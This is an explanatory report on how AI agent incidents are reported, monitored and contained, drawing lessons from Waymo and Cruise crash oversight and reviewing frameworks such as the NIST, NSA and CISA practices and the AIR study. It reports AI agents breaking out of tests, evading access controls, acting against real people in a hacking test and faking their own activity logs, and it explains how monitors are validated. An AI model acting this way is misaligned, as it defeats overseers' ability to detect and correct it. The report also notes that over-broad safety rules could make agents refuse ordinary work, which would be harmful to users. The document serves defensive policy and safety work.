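| Require plans for repairs, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | The EU doesn't require developers to share lessons with each other routinely |

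California already asks developers whether an incident involved internal use, so extending the law to tests would achieve little unless the state also lowers the harm threshold. Lowering it is probably the most valuable change, and would also make several of the other recommendations more useful.

Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that even a stronger reporting duty on large developers would cover too little. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run it on their own machines, where the developer can't see what it does. In June 2026 University of Toronto researchers showed that such models could power a worm (a program that spreads from device to device) that changed its strategy as it spread. Matias and Zhang want duties that extend to the businesses that adapt and deploy models. They also want the law to consider how independently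 an agent acts, where it works and which tools it has, because the computing used to train a model is a poor guide to any of these.

This would bring in many more reporters, including small firms that have never written an incident report. It would also require common definitions. Drug regulators can compare thousands of reports because the reports use agreed names for drugs and reactions, but Matias and Zhang note that no standards exist for AI incidents. Until reports use the same terms, no one can tell whether one model's agents evade access controls unusually often.

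The most practical objection concerns the volume of reports. If a developer runs a million test tasks a day and one in 1,000 produces a near miss, filing each separately would mean 1,000 reports a day. An understaffed state office would soon be overwhelmed, like a refinery operator in an alarm flood. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for less urgent events, with the option for companies to combine reports and remove names. When engineers are still containing a problem, they suggest a short notice followed by a fuller account. The developer in the example could send monthly totals with a random sample of cases, and report individually only the near misses in which an agent reached an outside system.

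Companies also worry about revealing trade secrets, and governments about publishing instructions for an attack. California addresses much of this by exempting the reports from public-records requests, but too much secrecy makes them useless to other developers. Removing names works well for a pilot among hundreds of thousands, but it does little to hide an AI company with a handful of competitors. A summary that mentioned visa applications would point to Anthropic even without the name. It may be better to publish the technical cause quickly and the company's name later, as software companies often do with security flaws. Large developers already have an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities and threats with each other, though the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how the agreement is used in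 practice.

Self-incrimination is harder to deal with. Hoefer points out that a candid report records what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which is the evidence a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. An American company has no constitutional right to withhold documents that incriminate it, but it can avoid writing them. It can also avoid looking for risks. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty to report arises only from a risk assessment, and nothing sets a minimum standard for the assessment, companies have a reason to do it badly or not at all.

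IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in reporting. A careless company could then escape responsibility by reporting promptly. One possible limit comes from NASA's system, which protects pilots only for unintentional mistakes that caused no accident. A law for AI could similarly limit protection by waiving the regulator's fine for a company that reports early, while still allowing the victim of a break-in to sue. Companies might still stay silent because damages could exceed the fine, so regulators would also need to penalise those that knowingly fail to report.

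### The federal process

No US federal law clearly requires developers to report when an agent breaks out of a test, according to Fischer and Presta. After Anthropic's disclosures in October, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, nevertheless said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). At its first formal meeting, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a way for companies to report them.

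Hoefer notes that the task force's process is broader than the guidance NIST, NSA and CISA published the next day, because it also covers hacks and jailbreaks, in which a person tricks a model into ignoring its restrictions. The three agencies accept reports of control incidents and near-misses, including many events that California's definition excludes, but their guidance is voluntary. California could combine the two approaches, because SB 53 lets the state accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own if the federal one is at least as strict.

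Outside auditors could check whether companies report what they should. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire them by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), and minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Suppose an auditor reads 2,000 randomly chosen transcripts and finds eight incidents, of which the company had recorded two. That would suggest that about three-quarters of incidents go unrecorded, although eight cases are too few for a precise estimate. To make this comparison, the auditor would need access to the transcripts as well as the company's own incident list.

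Incidents can also cross borders, as the breaches in Australia did. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Each government can pass on only what it knows, so the channel will depend on how well incidents are reported within each country.

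### Public incident databases

Public collections of AI incidents have the same weakness as NASA's reports, and they also get most of their entries from the press. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the few independent databases rely mainly on news and other published accounts. The first visa application dates from May 2026 and Anthropic disclosed it in October, so for five months there was no news story to base an entry on.

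The dates of entries can also mislead. In September 2026 the AI Incident Database, one of the largest collections, added a 2022 news report about a Kansas police lieutenant who had used licence-plate cameras to track his estranged wife. A graph of entries by the month they were added would show this as a September 2026 incident. The case also involves a person misusing a tool, so it has little in common with an agent breaking into a server.

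The OECD runs a monitor that automatically collects and classifies news stories. The AI-generated summary of one entry, *AI-Driven Autonomous Trucks Tested on U.S. Highways Raise Safety Concerns* (2026), mentions unnecessary braking but no reported harm. Such entries help identify hazards, but counting them together with injuries would make the total hard to interpret. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists agent activity that researchers and volunteers have found on the public internet. It doesn't depend on developers' disclosures or news coverage, but for some entries nobody has identified the agent's model or operator.

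These collections can show that a kind of failure has happened, and a team writing a safety case can search them for hazards it has overlooked. They can't show that incidents are becoming more common or that one company is safer than another, since a company that publishes its mistakes will appear more often than one that hides them.

Comparing two independent lists of incidents can give a rough estimate of how many are on neither. Suppose developers disclose 30 incidents in a year, outsiders find 20, and five appear on both lists. Developers have then disclosed a quarter of the incidents that outsiders found. If they disclosed the same share of all incidents, the total is about 120, of which 75 are on neither list. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking and releasing some and counting how many reappear in a second catch. The estimate is too low if conspicuous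 incidents are more likely to reach both lists, or if developers disclose an incident only after a journalist asks about it.

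## Driverless cars as a test of these methods

Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to several other American cities. Its cars show how established safety methods work on autonomous software. They drive in ordinary traffic, where police and bystanders can see their mistakes and cameras on buses can record them. A federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), can demand crash reports and oversees recalls. Waymo also publishes its mileage, so researchers can calculate crash rates. It can send new software to the whole fleet at once.

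Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is close to the 275 million miles needed to test a death rate, although that calculation assumed no deaths and unchanging software.

### How the cars are monitored

A driverless car's software checks the car's sensors, computers and brakes for faults. If the car can't continue, it has to reach a safe stop by itself, because nobody inside is expected to take over. It can stop where it is or pull over first. Pulling over clears the lane after a minor scrape, but moving at all can be dangerous if someone is lying next to the car.

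When the software is unsure what to do, the car can stop and send a question to a person. Waymo calls the people who answer these questions "fleet response" agents, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). This practice is remote assistance, in which the person gives information or advice and the software keeps driving, whereas in remote driving the person controls the steering and brakes.

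A driverless car's sensors also record crashes, so its operator can usually reconstruct one soon afterwards. Makers of ordinary driver-assistance systems may not learn of a crash unless the owner contacts them, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. Waymo's recordings are detailed enough to estimate how much a collision changed each vehicle's speed. In 41% of its reported collisions, the change was less than 1 mph.

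### Crash reports without mileage

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) relaxed several of the rules:

| | Before 16 June 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag, towed vehicle, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | Report within one day, update on the tenth | Report within five days, update when there is news |
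| Less serious crash of a driverless car | Report almost any contact | Report monthly if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved |
| Two companies involved in one crash | Both report | Usually one reports |

A company that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025), Consumer Reports objected that the changes dropped some useful reports and did little about companies that under-report. The new damage threshold removes many trivial events, but it also makes trends misleading, because the number of reports could fall after June 2025 even if the cars drove exactly as before.

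The order was designed to help NHTSA find defects, and it is a poor source of crash rates because companies don't have to report how many cars they run or how far those cars drive. A company with twice as many crashes as another may have driven ten times as far.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found further problems in the reports of 2,450 crashes. Waymo enters "none" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise, a former competitor, entered "remote", so a researcher who selects "none" for 2021 to 2024 gets 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company. Towing is also a poor sign of severity, because companies tow cars that can't restart their driving systems even if the damage is slight. In 791 crashes only the driverless car needed a tow, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle did. Companies also write their own crash descriptions, and in at least 20 of 112 crashes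 that set off an airbag, the description didn't mention it.

The order also covers only crashes. If a car drives past a stopped school bus and hits nobody, the company has nothing to report.

### Waymo's record against human drivers

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) independently compares driverless cars with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. Human drivers don't report most scrapes, so the researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver, which had covered about 50 million miles by the end of 2024. The researchers compared those 64 crashes with police-reported crashes in the same areas, leaving out motorways.

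| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| With a known injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Hit another vehicle from behind | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Were hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Involved a cyclist | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

Waymo's overall rate was 68% lower. The last two intervals include 1, so they don't show a difference in either direction, and the cyclist figure is based on three crashes. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, where it had only two crashes.

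No Waymo crash in the study was fatal, but this is weak evidence that the cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. At the human rate, cars driving 50 million miles would be in about 1.1 fatal crashes on average, and would have a one in three chance (e<sup>−1.1</sup>) of being in none.

Waymo's own researchers wrote the latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covers 56.7 million miles. They divided the crashes into 11 types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo has since applied the same methods to all 271.3 million miles. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. For crashes with a serious injury or death, its figures imply about three, compared with 58 for human drivers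 over the same distance. Because three is such a small number, the 95% interval for that reduction is wide, from about 85% to 99%.

Waymo's estimate of the injury rate for human drivers is two and a half times the IIHS figure. Waymo raises the police figures by nearly half to allow for unreported crashes. It also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be busier and more dangerous, while IIHS averages over whole urban areas. Either choice is defensible. Waymo's rate for its own cars is about 55% below even the lower IIHS figure for humans, so the choice between these benchmarks changes the size of Waymo's advantage but doesn't eliminate it.

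A better objection to the injury figures is that nearly half the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside to be hurt. Jang estimates that this explains about 42% of the gap between driverless and human-driven vehicles in the share of crashes that injure someone. But empty cars can't explain why Waymo has fewer crashes of all kinds.

Another objection is that Waymo's cars are newer than most. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study that tested this using insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Compared with human drivers in recent vehicles with modern safety features, Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries.

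Together these studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than the average human driver on the city streets where they have driven. But that average includes drunk and distracted drivers. The record also combines many software versions, so it is weaker evidence about the latest one. It provides no evidence about companies that don't publish their mileage.

### Cruise after the collision of October 2023

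On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her underneath. According to Cruise, the software had classified the collision as a side impact. If the car had waited for a person to check the cameras, it might have blocked a lane for several minutes, which is a minor problem after hitting a pedestrian.

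According to a report Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel (Cruise, 2024), more than 100 employees, including some who briefed officials, knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. Cruise's staff planned to play a 45-second video, let it "speak for itself" and answer questions. But in three meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and the staff didn't mention the dragging. The company's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed their car for the first collision.

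A bad connection can't explain the omission from Cruise's written reports. The form called for details of what happened after the crash, but according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise left out the dragging on 3 and 11 October and did not include it until 3 November. By then, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had suspended Cruise's driverless permit, saying it had learned of the dragging from another agency.

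Cruise sent NHTSA the full video on 3 October, which is evidence that it didn't plan to hide the dragging from that agency. The law firm Quinn Emanuel concluded in its report that staff had meant to show the video to everyone. However, Cruise paid for the report, and the lawyers didn't interview the regulators and couldn't establish which video the Department of Motor Vehicles had seen. General Motors blamed poor leadership, and the report described an adversarial approach to regulators (Welch, 2024, *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*).

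Cruise stopped driverless service across the country and recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, Newsday reports. In September 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty, and that December General Motors stopped funding the taxi business. The other driver had caused the first collision, so Cruise might have suffered much less harm if it had given a full account on the first day.

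The consent order also required Cruise to report its software updates, known traffic violations, safety measurements and mileage by postcode, normally every 90 days. Cruise had to state which results would make it reduce its operations, and these thresholds were much like the limits on safety performance indicators. The Standing General Order doesn't require any of this from any company, although Teoh and colleagues want every operator to report mileage by month and location.

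### When every car asks for help at once

On 20 December 2025 a power failure put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a confirmation request to a person first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The cars sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and those waiting for answers added to the congestion.

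An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 1,000 cars share a remote team that can answer 40 questions a minute. On a normal day each car drives for an hour between questions, so the team receives about 17 a minute and has time to spare. In a blackout each car drives for only ten minutes before it has to ask again. The wait, W minutes, grows until questions arrive no faster than the team can answer them:

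1,000 / (10 + W) = 40

The wait, W, is therefore 15 minutes, and about 600 of the 1,000 cars are stopped at any moment. Doubling the team would cut the wait to two and a half minutes, with 200 cars stopped. If each car needed help only every 30 minutes, the original team could keep up.

A shared team is economical as long as cars need help at different times. The blackout was a common-cause failure because it made all the cars need help at once. Stopping to wait is reasonable for one car, but it blocked streets when many cars did it.

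City officials described more serious effects than the delays and congestion Waymo acknowledged. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had started the power failure. Waymo apologised at a city hearing and said the surge had also slowed answers on its hotline for emergency crews. The surge that stalled the cars therefore also delayed the help crews needed to get them moved. The figure of 7,000 crossings may well be accurate, but judging how well the fleet coped also requires knowing how many cars got stuck and for how long.

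Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless cars quoted by Fortune (2025), called this an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That is largely right, since Waymo could have taken cars off the road sooner, but the software also determined how often they asked for help. Waymo eventually told the fleet to pull over and park, then brought cars back to its depots in groups. It later began updating the software to give cars more information about power failures, according to Smart Cities Dive. This should reduce requests for help, though another kind of citywide emergency could produce a similar surge. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor quoted by Insurance Journal, wants regulators to set rules for remote operations. Regulators could require each company to show, in a drill, that its team can cope when most of its cars ask for help at once.

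### The school-bus recall

American drivers must usually stop when a school bus is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta did not stay stopped for one. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo found a software problem that could make a car slow or stop for a bus and then drive on. Waymo updated the software on 17 November, eight weeks after the Atlanta incident.

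The formal recall came on 10 December and covered 3,067 cars. In US law, a recall is a notice that vehicles have a safety defect and need a remedy, even if the owner never has to visit a garage. Waymo had updated the software 23 days earlier, so the recall mainly put the defect and repair on the public record.

Waymo updated its software quickly, but its cars continued to pass stopped school buses illegally. *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, in Transport Topics, reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations, five of them after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that updates were in place. The total had reached 24 by 20 January, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026). Waymo said that the November update had made its cars better than human drivers at this task. Checking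 that claim requires knowing how many stopped buses the cars encountered, because five violations in 500 encounters would be a rate 100 times higher than five in 50,000. It should be possible to count the encounters from Waymo's recordings.

One violation after the recall had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo car in Austin came upon a bus loading children at 7:55 a.m. on 12 January. The car was the first vehicle to stop, and it then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

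The car had stopped correctly, but the agent who was supposed to resolve its uncertainty gave the wrong answer. Better recognition of school buses might have made the question unnecessary, but updating the car can't make the agent's answer more reliable. Waymo could require a second person to agree before a car passes a possible school bus. This would add to the agents' workload, which matters in a blackout, but waiting behind a bus usually takes less than a minute.

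The Austin district had asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school, which was a simpler form of containment. Waymo refused because it believed its updates were sufficient. A pause would have cost it some fares for a few hours a day, but it would have prevented the violation on 12 January without anyone having to predict whether the software or the remote staff would make the next mistake.

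## Incident response procedures written for AI agents

Waymo could reconstruct each school-bus violation from its cars' recordings and send every car a correction, even if the correction didn't fully work. A company whose AI agent has done something harmful often has less information about what happened.

The failure may not recur when engineers try to reproduce it. A generative model's output is partly random, so the same request can lead to different actions. If an agent makes a particular mistake in one run out of 20, engineers have to repeat the task about 60 times for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once, so five clean reruns are very weak evidence that the problem is gone.

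The damage also spreads across services. In one task an agent may send an email, change a customer record and start a payment, and each service has its own log and its own way of undoing actions. The fault may also lie in behaviour the model learned in training, which engineers can't correct by editing a line of code as they would in an ordinary program. They can retrain the model, or keep it and change its instructions, tools and permissions. A company that rents its model from a supplier can usually do only the latter.

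NIST (2026) published the abstract of a workshop talk by Robert Saul, who runs the team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers with incidents. Saul argues that the standard stages of incident response still apply but each needs rethinking for AI, and that companies are adopting AI faster than they update their response plans.

### The ten US practices

The ten voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026, along with their definition of a control incident, cover five stages:

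| Stage | Practice | Compared with ordinary cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls | Mostly ordinary |
| Prepare | 2. Build the readiness of staff and organisation | Ordinary |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Ordinary aim, but the agent has permission to be there |
| Detect | 4. Validate and secure the monitors | Largely new, because the threat is the company's own software |
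| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence | Ordinary, with new kinds of record |
| Respond | 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Ordinary |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume | Largely new |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Ordinary |
| Report | 9. Notify government | Ordinary, though the incidents are new |
| Report | 10. Share information publicly | Ordinary |

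The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. They particularly concern unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards, according to *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026). The practices may also suit companies that use agents but don't train or test them, and NSA urges every organisation using AI to adopt them.

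Most of the preparation is standard security work. An agent should have only the access its task requires, reach only listed network addresses through a monitored gateway, and run on machines that the company discards after one use. NIST, NSA and CISA cite existing guidance for nine of their ten technical controls. The exception is the advice to give agents instructions that clearly state the limits of the task, which would not apply to a firewall.

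Some of the other nine are less ordinary than their references suggest. The agencies want developers to restrict the channels through which an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model unmonitored, and to prevent agents from coordinating with each other without authorisation. Security teams usually worry about intruders doing these things rather than a program the company started itself. The agencies also want developers to test their controls with both people and AI systems, but to use AI systems only where an action outside the test's limits couldn't harm a critical system.

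The agencies recommend staff drills, partnerships with outside auditors, and a channel through which outsiders can report incidents. Such a channel would have been useful in 2026, when outsiders found several incidents that developers hadn't disclosed. The agencies also say developers should score incidents by severity, but they list severity scores among the areas for future work, so for now two companies could score the same event differently.

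Detection is harder than in an ordinary break-in because the agent uses passwords that its operator gave it. A monitor can't treat the login as suspicious, so it has to assess the purpose of each action. The monitor also needs testing, as a shutdown valve does. One way is to plant harmful actions among an agent's real ones and count how many the monitor flags. Security teams have long protected logs from intruders, but they also need to protect them from the agent by storing them where it can't write. METR found that OpenAI's test agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.

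Discarding machines after one use can conflict with keeping evidence, so the company has to copy the logs elsewhere first.

After an ordinary security breach, engineers remove the intruder and restore a clean system. After a control incident, the model that caused it is often put back into use and may try the same thing again, so the company needs evidence that the containment will hold. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, faced this problem in 2026. In August it reported that agents in a hacking test had acted against real people, outside their task. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it paused its riskiest hacking tests and committed to three changes before resuming them: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring while tests run, and a review of how it designs tests. On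 1 October, the institute announced that it had made all three changes and could resume most of its testing.

### Frameworks from industry and Japan

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) came out a year before the US practices and is more specific about who does what. In its example, an engineer takes a model offline, the incident commander is accountable for the decision, lawyers advise, and the communications team is told. To contain an incident, staff can disable the agent's tools, return to an earlier model, limit the rate of requests or require a person's approval. They later retrain or patch the model, replace keys, and check the model's performance and safety before using it again.

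The coalition, an industry group, wrote mainly for companies under attack. Its list of incident types includes models that become less accurate over time and models that produce harmful output unprompted, but all six sample playbooks deal with attacks, such as false training data or hidden instructions. None of them provides a plan for an agent that breaks a rule without an attacker's help, which is the case the US practices address.

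In Japan, the AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) starts from the premise that incidents are inevitable. It asks how well an organisation can see what its AI is doing and how precisely it can intervene:

| | Can intervene | Can't intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Can see what is happening | The ideal: rapid, limited containment | Staff recognise the trouble but can't stop it |
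| Can't see what is happening | Staff don't know the cause, so they stop too much | Unmanaged, the most dangerous position |

The lower left-hand box describes a common problem. If a company has separate agents for bookings, invoices and complaints, and staff can't tell which one is sending out private data, they have to stop all three. Better logs would let them stop only the one at fault. The institute also proposes an AI "incident judge" that would infer the cause and decide how much to contain. This could save time, provided the judge doesn't make the same mistakes as the agent. The framework is still conceptual, and detailed implementation guides are expected later.

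The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and research groups, proposes in *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* that three factors should determine how closely to monitor an agent: how much harm a failure could do, whether anyone could reverse it, and what the agent's design allows it to do, such as choosing its own tools or remembering earlier sessions. An agent that drafts website text in a test environment needs little monitoring, but one that moves money needs a monitor that can halt it mid-task, because the partnership classes financial transactions as irreversible, along with deleting data and sending messages.

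This ranking is useful because monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent. But the ranking depends on knowing beforehand what the agent can do. An agent ranked lowest because it runs in a test environment should be ranked highest if it breaks out, but no one will have reclassified it.

### AIR: an agent that responds to its own incidents

These frameworks rely mostly on people to respond. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) tested whether an agent could detect, contain and repair an incident itself, then write a rule to prevent it from happening again.

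Each AIR rule has three parts, written mostly in plain English. In one example, the trigger is the tool that runs Python code, the check asks whether a sensitive file has been copied into an unprotected folder, and the remedy is to delete the copy and confirm that no other sensitive files are exposed. AIR then works like this:

1. After each step, AIR selects the rules that apply to the tool the agent has just used.
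2. The agent inspects its surroundings and recent actions and decides whether any of those checks describes what has happened.
3. If one does, the agent carries out the remedy with its own tools and abandons the original task.
4. The agent writes a new rule that describes the dangerous plan instead of its result. After the file incident, the new rule blocks any plan to copy files from system folders to users' folders.
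5. In later tasks, AIR compares each plan with the new rules before the agent acts.

The new rule in this example is broader than the incident that prompted it. It would also stop an agent from copying a harmless settings file. A company that accumulated hundreds of such rules might find its agents refusing ordinary work.

Xiao and colleagues tested three agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5: one that writes and runs code, a simulated household robot, and one that uses a web browser. They took dangerous tasks from existing test collections and wrote between one and five AIR rules for each category of danger. Many tasks caused no incident, because the agent refused or wasn't capable enough. Adding up the study's results by category gives these totals:

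| Agent | Tasks that caused an incident | Detected | Repaired | Repeat prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 567 of 750 | 542 (96%) | 122 of 122 where repair was possible | 535 (94%) |
| Robot | 143 of 250 | 143 (100%) | 134 (94%) | 138 (97%) |
| Browser | 47 of 210 | 44 (94%) | 43 (91%) | 43 (91%) |

These rates are high, but the repair figure for the code agent covers only seven of its 25 categories. The study treated the harm in the other 18, which account for 445 of the 567 incidents, as irreversible. For example, once an agent has posted a private file online, deleting the post doesn't make the file private again. For most of the 567 incidents, AIR could therefore help only with similar incidents in the future.

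The checks took 7 to 12 seconds on average, repairs 11 to 26 seconds, and writing a new rule 36 to 94 seconds. Checking made safe tasks take 44% longer for the robot and 40% longer for the browser agent. Xiao and colleagues suggest reducing the delay by running a simple filter first, or by having a smaller model do the checks in parallel.

AIR raised no false alarms on 85 safe tasks. By the rule for failure-free tests, this supports a claim of fewer than one false alarm in about 28 tasks, so a company running 1,000 tasks a night could still have 35 unnecessary stops. The browser agent also failed 27 of its 35 safe tasks for unrelated reasons, which makes its lack of false alarms less informative. The code agent was not tested on safe tasks.

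When GPT-5 wrote the rules from three examples, detection fell to between 85% and 96%. Some of its rules were too narrow, such as one that covered a metal fork in a microwave but no other metal object. Others called for impossible remedies, such as restoring a deleted file. Repairs were slower and less successful when the agent had to work them out without written remedies. Incidents recurred more often when AIR couldn't add new rules.

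The main weakness is that the same model acts, judges whether its action was harmful, repairs the damage and writes the new rule, so a misunderstanding at the first step can carry through to the last. The study didn't test an agent that was trying to hide what it had done. It mostly tested dangers that its designers had written rules for, and it compared AIR with no rival system because the designers knew of none. Many of the incidents began with a dangerous instruction or a fraudulent web page, so they wouldn't count as control incidents under the US definition. The results suggest that an agent can clean up well after a recognised mistake, but they provide little evidence about agents that break rules on their own initiative.

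### A night of wrong refunds

Suppose an online shop lets an agent answer customers and issue refunds overnight. The agent normally issues 30 refunds an hour, averaging €40, nearly all for parcels that customers have returned or the carrier has lost. At 10 p.m. one night, the shop switches to a newer version of the model. At 1 a.m. a delayed delivery leads many customers to complain, and the agent starts refunding orders that are only late. It issues 90 wrong refunds an hour on top of the usual 30. If nobody notices until staff arrive at 8 a.m., the shop will have paid 630 wrong refunds, or €25,200.

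An alarm could sound when the past hour's refunds reach 60, twice the usual number, but it would take 20 minutes to sound, by which time the agent would have issued 30 wrong refunds. Comparing each refund with the warehouse's and carrier's records, which the agent can't change, gives a better signal. On an ordinary night, 2% of refunds match neither a return nor a loss, because the shop sometimes gives refunds as a goodwill gesture. If the alarm sounds when five of the last 20 refunds have no match, chance alone will trigger it on fewer than one night in 80, provided the unmatched refunds are independent. On this night, it sounds at the fifth wrong refund, after just over three minutes. AIR might react to the first one, but it would rely on the same model that had just approved the refund to recognize the error.

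The alarm program then withdraws the agent's permission to issue refunds and calls the engineer on duty. AI Investigations' *First Hours* (2026), a draft checklist for responders, calls this "cut the hands, not the brain". The agent can keep answering questions while refund requests wait for staff. Saul (2026) recommends deciding beforehand what a company can isolate without breaking its service, and what doing nothing would cost. Here, doing nothing costs €60 a minute, while an unnecessary stop makes about 30 customers an hour wait until morning, so the program shouldn't need anyone's approval to stop refunds. Saul also advises listing every account and key an agent uses, which would show whether the shop's daytime staff share the agent's refund key.

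Before changing anything else, the engineer notes the time and copies:

- the agent's transcripts since 10 p.m.;
- the model's version and settings, and the instructions and refund policy it was using;
- the payment provider's own list of refunds, in case the agent's record is incomplete;
- the warehouse and carrier records as they stood that night.

Engineers disconnect payments and replay one of the conversations 20 times. The new model grants a refund in 12 runs and the old one in none, so the change of model is the most likely cause. A clearer instruction reduces this to one run in 20 for the new model, which is still too many. The shop can't retrain the model, so it goes back to the old version, which is possible only while the supplier still offers it. It also changes the payment program to hold any unmatched refund until a person approves it.

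Staff then check every unmatched refund since 10 p.m. They find four more wrong ones from before the complaints began, too few to have set off the alarm, for a total of nine, or €360. The shop cancels any that the payment provider hasn't processed. To recover the rest, it would have to ask customers to return money they received in good faith, and for this amount it is probably better to let them keep it. Staff also look for customers whom the agent wrongly refused, since a refund alarm can't detect those.

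The old version can restart the next evening because it has run normally at night for months. Before it restarts, staff send five fake unmatched refunds through a test account to confirm that the payment program holds them and that the alarm withdraws the agent's permission. The new version needs more evidence. Engineers replay 300 saved conversations in which no refund was due. If the agent issues no refunds, the result would support a claim of at most one wrong refund per 100 such conversations. They also replay conversations in which a refund was due, since an agent that refuses everyone would pass the first test. Someone outside the team that runs the agent checks the results, and the new version starts with a tenth of customers during the day.

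NIST, NSA and CISA give unauthorised financial transactions as an example of a control incident, but €360 may be too small to qualify. The shop would need the same alarm and stop either way.

### Who rehearses

Public evidence that organisations rehearse for AI incidents comes mainly from government exercises. More than 50 experts from agencies and companies attended CISA's first exercise, at a Microsoft office in Virginia, according to SecurityWeek. Cisco's *Enhancing AI Security Incident Response Through Collaborative Exercises* lists OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, the FBI and the NSA among the participants. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* page reports that a second exercise tested a draft playbook with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The first exercise focused on incidents that threaten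 an AI system or its data, so it was better practice for responding to an attack on an agent than to misconduct by the agent itself.

Other organisations are still preparing. The US government's AI Action Plan calls for adding AI to existing incident response doctrine, according to Raunak and Cihon's *AI Incident Management* (2026), presented at NIST's workshop in May. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists updating the agency's general incident guide among the work still to do. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) includes investigations of misalignment incidents in its early guidelines, but describes full safety cases as something the company is working towards.

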